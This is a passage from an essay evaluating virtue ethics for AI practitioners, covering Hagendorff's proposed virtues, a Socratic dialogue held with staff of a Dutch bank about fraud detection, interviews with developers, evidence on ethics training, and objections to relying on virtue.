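Because these virtues come from guidelines, they partly share the emphasis that Hagendorff had criticised. Another researcher might sort the principles differently, for instance by putting privacy under justice. But a virtue can cover more than the principle it came from. In Hagendorff's account, a just practitioner would use AI only where doing so is fair, which could mean deciding not to build the CV tool.

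Mental habits and outside pressures, which psychologists call "bounded ethicality", often lead people with good motives to act against their own values. Hagendorff adds two second-order virtues to deal with these. Prudence, or practical wisdom, here mainly means recognising one's own weaknesses, while fortitude is the courage to act on one's convictions under pressure.

Prudence is meant to counter obstacles such as these:

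- quick, intuitive reactions where a decision needs careful thought
- unconscious prejudice
- favouring one's own group, so that harm to data labellers abroad seems less serious than harm to colleagues
- self-serving bias, which leads most people to rate themselves as more ethical than average and to blame others for mistakes
- wrongly predicting that one will act on one's values when the time comes
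- moral disengagement, the excuses that Bandura described

Fortitude is meant to counter time pressure, financial incentives, the wish to fit in and obedience to managers.

Some of these obstacles are better documented than others. Hagendorff cites research suggesting that ethical decisions take mental energy, which tired people lack. But a 2021 project in 36 laboratories, with about 3,500 participants, found almost no evidence that using self-control depletes it.

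The evidence on time pressure is more dramatic, though it comes from a small study. In a 1973 experiment that Hagendorff also cites, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped. The result suggests that a company might improve conduct more by postponing a launch to give staff more time than by asking them to think about virtue.

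Hagendorff proposes reducing stress and time pressure. For individuals, he recommends learning about the virtues and how to fix common problems, making public commitments, and discussing real or fictional dilemmas with colleagues. For organisations, he recommends managers who set an example, a caring culture, openness to outside criticism, and hiring more women. He expects hiring more women to be one of the most effective measures because women are less tolerant of unethical conduct in surveys. Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with engineers does not support this.

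Hagendorff is sceptical of programmes that simply reward compliance and punish violations, because people may neglect whatever the programme leaves out and treat a penalty as a price for breaking the rules. For the second point, he cites a study of Israeli day-care centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after some centres began to fine them for it. Hagendorff also warns that practitioners may resist ethics programmes that management forces on them. He suggests announcing a programme well before it starts, since people accept a policy more readily when its burdens are not immediate.

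In 2020 Hagendorff presented virtue ethics as more promising than principles. By 2022 he was calling it a complement to them. The later position is easier to defend, because even a just data scientist has to choose a fairness metric and may overlook career gaps unless a checklist includes them.

### A Socratic dialogue at a Dutch bank

*The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) tries out one way to develop these virtues. A Socratic dialogue is a structured group discussion of a moral question, based on one participant's own experience. Seven employees of a Dutch bank volunteered: four data scientists, two legal specialists and an expert in compliance and ethics. All had worked with the AI systems the bank uses to detect fraud and terrorist financing. An outside facilitator led the session, which lasted about two and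 a half hours.

The dialogue had five phases:

1. The group agreed on a question that facts and law could not settle: "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?"
2. Each participant described a relevant experience, and the group voted for one to examine. They then questioned the person who had told it, without giving opinions or advice.
3. Each participant imagined being in that person's place and described what they would feel, think and do.
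4. They formed judgements about the case and tested them against one another.
5. They looked for the value at the heart of the problem.

The group chose a case from a legal specialist who had once taken a call from a bank customer with a frozen account. The customer had an Arabic surname and had donated to an Islamic foundation. The bank's procedure required the specialist to say that the freeze was related to terrorism and transfer the call at once. The specialist found the customer's explanation plausible and asked a manager, who repeated the instruction. The customer turned out to have done nothing wrong.

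The data scientists reacted differently to this story. One would have sympathised with the customer but supported the investigation, and would not have felt so bad about the call. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to know how often such alerts were correct. The discussion of feelings had thus led to a question about the system's precision, which the bank could measure.

Wilders and colleagues drew 24 short maxims from the notes, some of which conflict. In one, empathy is important in judging whether someone is a criminal, but in another it should play a part only when the machine is uncertain. The group settled on human dignity as the underlying value.

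Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue cultivated practical wisdom and fortitude, but their evidence is thin. They did not assess the participants before and after the session, compare them with another group or report any later change at the bank. The researchers identified the virtues in the notes using Hagendorff's framework, and the participants never named them. Disagreeing with colleagues at a facilitator's invitation also takes much less courage than refusing a manager's instruction.

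The study does show that practitioners can examine a real case in more depth than a questionnaire usually requires. A team that had only filled in a form might never have heard about the phone call.

### Interviews about ethical judgement

Developers would hardly need training in judgement if they already had good judgement and the freedom to use it. Griffin, Green and Welie (2024) interviewed 40 developers from around the world in 2022 for *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, so people interested in ethics were probably more likely to accept.

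Most of the developers knew about ethical debates in their field. Three were unaware of them, five had a vague idea, 22 could explain at least one specific issue, and ten gave a more detailed account. In the previous five years, 27 had faced a situation at work where they were unsure what the ethical choice was.

The researchers asked the developers where they had gone, or would go, for help. Fifteen named colleagues, 11 named managers, and nine said there was nowhere to go. One would have asked the people affected by the system, and nobody mentioned a code of ethics.

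Few of the developers had received much ethics training. Eleven had none, and the 16 who had been trained at work had learned only about research integrity, data security and privacy. All 38 developers who answered the question thought they should have some exposure to ethics, but many disliked the idea of separate courses. They preferred to discuss ethics as part of their daily work, ideally with experts in the field where people would use the system.

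Griffin and colleagues conclude that developers have the will to act ethically but lack the skill. This seems right for most of the 27 developers, who did not know what to do. But better judgement would not have helped four of them, who knew what was right but could not do it. Three of those four left their team or company as a result.

### Whether ethics training changes behaviour

There is more evidence on ethics training in general than on virtue training for AI, because universities and companies have trained people in ethics for decades. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 evaluations of courses for scientists and found a modest overall effect. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) combined 25 programmes and found a "minimal impact" on people's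 ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. In both meta-analyses, the results depended partly on what the instructors taught and how.

Later courses may be better. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* (2024) still describes the effects of most programmes as "modest at best", but adds that recent reviews suggest improvement. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* (2023), however, endorses the view of Michael Kalichman, a specialist in research ethics education, that nobody knows whether such training works, because courses differ so much in their aims and in how researchers evaluate them.

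A course can also succeed by one measure and fail by another. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, which analysed 75 effects from 30 studies, concludes that researchers should examine each learning outcome separately. A test at the end of a course can show that a data scientist knows what indirect discrimination is. Finding out whether they will delay a launch because of it is much harder, because someone would have to observe their work months later.

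Knowledge of ethics alone does not seem to be enough to make people behave better. Hagendorff cites studies by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, who found that ethics professors generally behave no better than other professors. Training may even make people overconfident. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports an exercise that did not have the intended effect and seemed, if anything, to encourage scientists to rationalise such practices. The paper suggests that reforming research institutions may work better than reforming individuals.

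An experiment reported in 2020 shows that ethics teaching can change what people do, at least for a while. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned the discussion groups of more than 1,300 students to the ethics of eating meat or of giving to charity. Campus receipts for about 500 of the students showed that the share of food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% after the class on meat and did not fall after the class on charity. But the class on meat presented arguments about one specific choice that students could make on their own, whereas a developer who wants to delay a product needs other people to agree.

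The virtue-based approach has no better evidence of changing behaviour than the rule-based approach its advocates criticise, and probably has less. McNamara and colleagues tested a code of ethics in a randomised experiment, but there seems to be no such experiment on virtue training for AI practitioners. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning teams to a series of dialogues, a checklist or neither, and comparing the tools the teams build.

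### Objections to relying on virtue

Virtue is hard to verify. An auditor can find out whether a company tested its CV tool on women, but not whether its data scientists are just. Khurana complains that value-driven work on principles is hard to audit, and work on character has the same problem. Griffin and colleagues accept that practical wisdom is difficult to measure. Asking practitioners to rate themselves would not solve this, since Hagendorff's own account of self-serving bias predicts that they will rate themselves highly.

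A supporter could answer that a company can check for the conditions and results of good judgement, for instance by recording how often an employee's objection changed a product and by testing the finished tool. This is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of checking that virtue was supposed to make less important.

Training judgement can also place the burden on employees with little power. One developer told Griffin and colleagues about a credit model that lent much less to women than to men. The developer raised this with a manager, who answered, "Ah, it is what it is." The developer had shown both prudence and fortitude, but the model stayed as it was. Another developer expected companies to blacklist anyone who reported a problem publicly.

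Hagendorff can reply that he counts managers as practitioners, so the manager needed fortitude too, and that half of his proposals concern the organisation. Wilders and colleagues also accept that dialogue cannot remove unequal power or bad incentives. But a company can choose only the cheapest proposals. It can pay for a workshop on courage, keep the same launch date, and then blame its staff for not speaking up.

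Companies can use virtue for public relations as easily as principles. The 2020 version of Hagendorff's framework presents this as an advantage, suggesting that the public will quickly forgive mistakes by practitioners with a reputation for virtue. A company that advertises its engineers' good character also promises less than one that publishes principles, because outsiders have no specific commitment to hold it to. Khurana hopes that sincere people would resist such misuse, but customers and regulators can't easily tell who is sincere.

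Mussgnug (2025) argues in *Technology as uncharted territory* that treating AI as a new moral domain, with its own principles and virtues, can lead developers to ignore norms that already exist where people use their systems. In mental health care, for example, clinicians rule out alternative conditions before making a diagnosis, and they keep what patients tell them confidential. Some developers of mental health chatbots have shared users' data widely, including for advertising. They could have recognized that this was wrong from therapists' long-established norm of confidentiality, without a new AI virtue.

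The relevant norms for the CV tool include those of psychologists who design selection tests and check that the tests predict job performance. A team that sees itself mainly as virtuous AI developers might try to work out fair selection from first principles and repeat mistakes these psychologists already know how to avoid.

Established norms can be unjust, as many hiring customs have been. Mussgnug therefore asks developers to start from existing norms but allows departures they can justify. General AI principles and standard fairness metrics can be unjust too, so this criticism is a reason to train judgement on cases from the field, with people who know it, rather than return to checklists. The bank's dialogue partly did this, but all seven participants worked for the bank, so the group discussed the frozen account without hearing from any customer.
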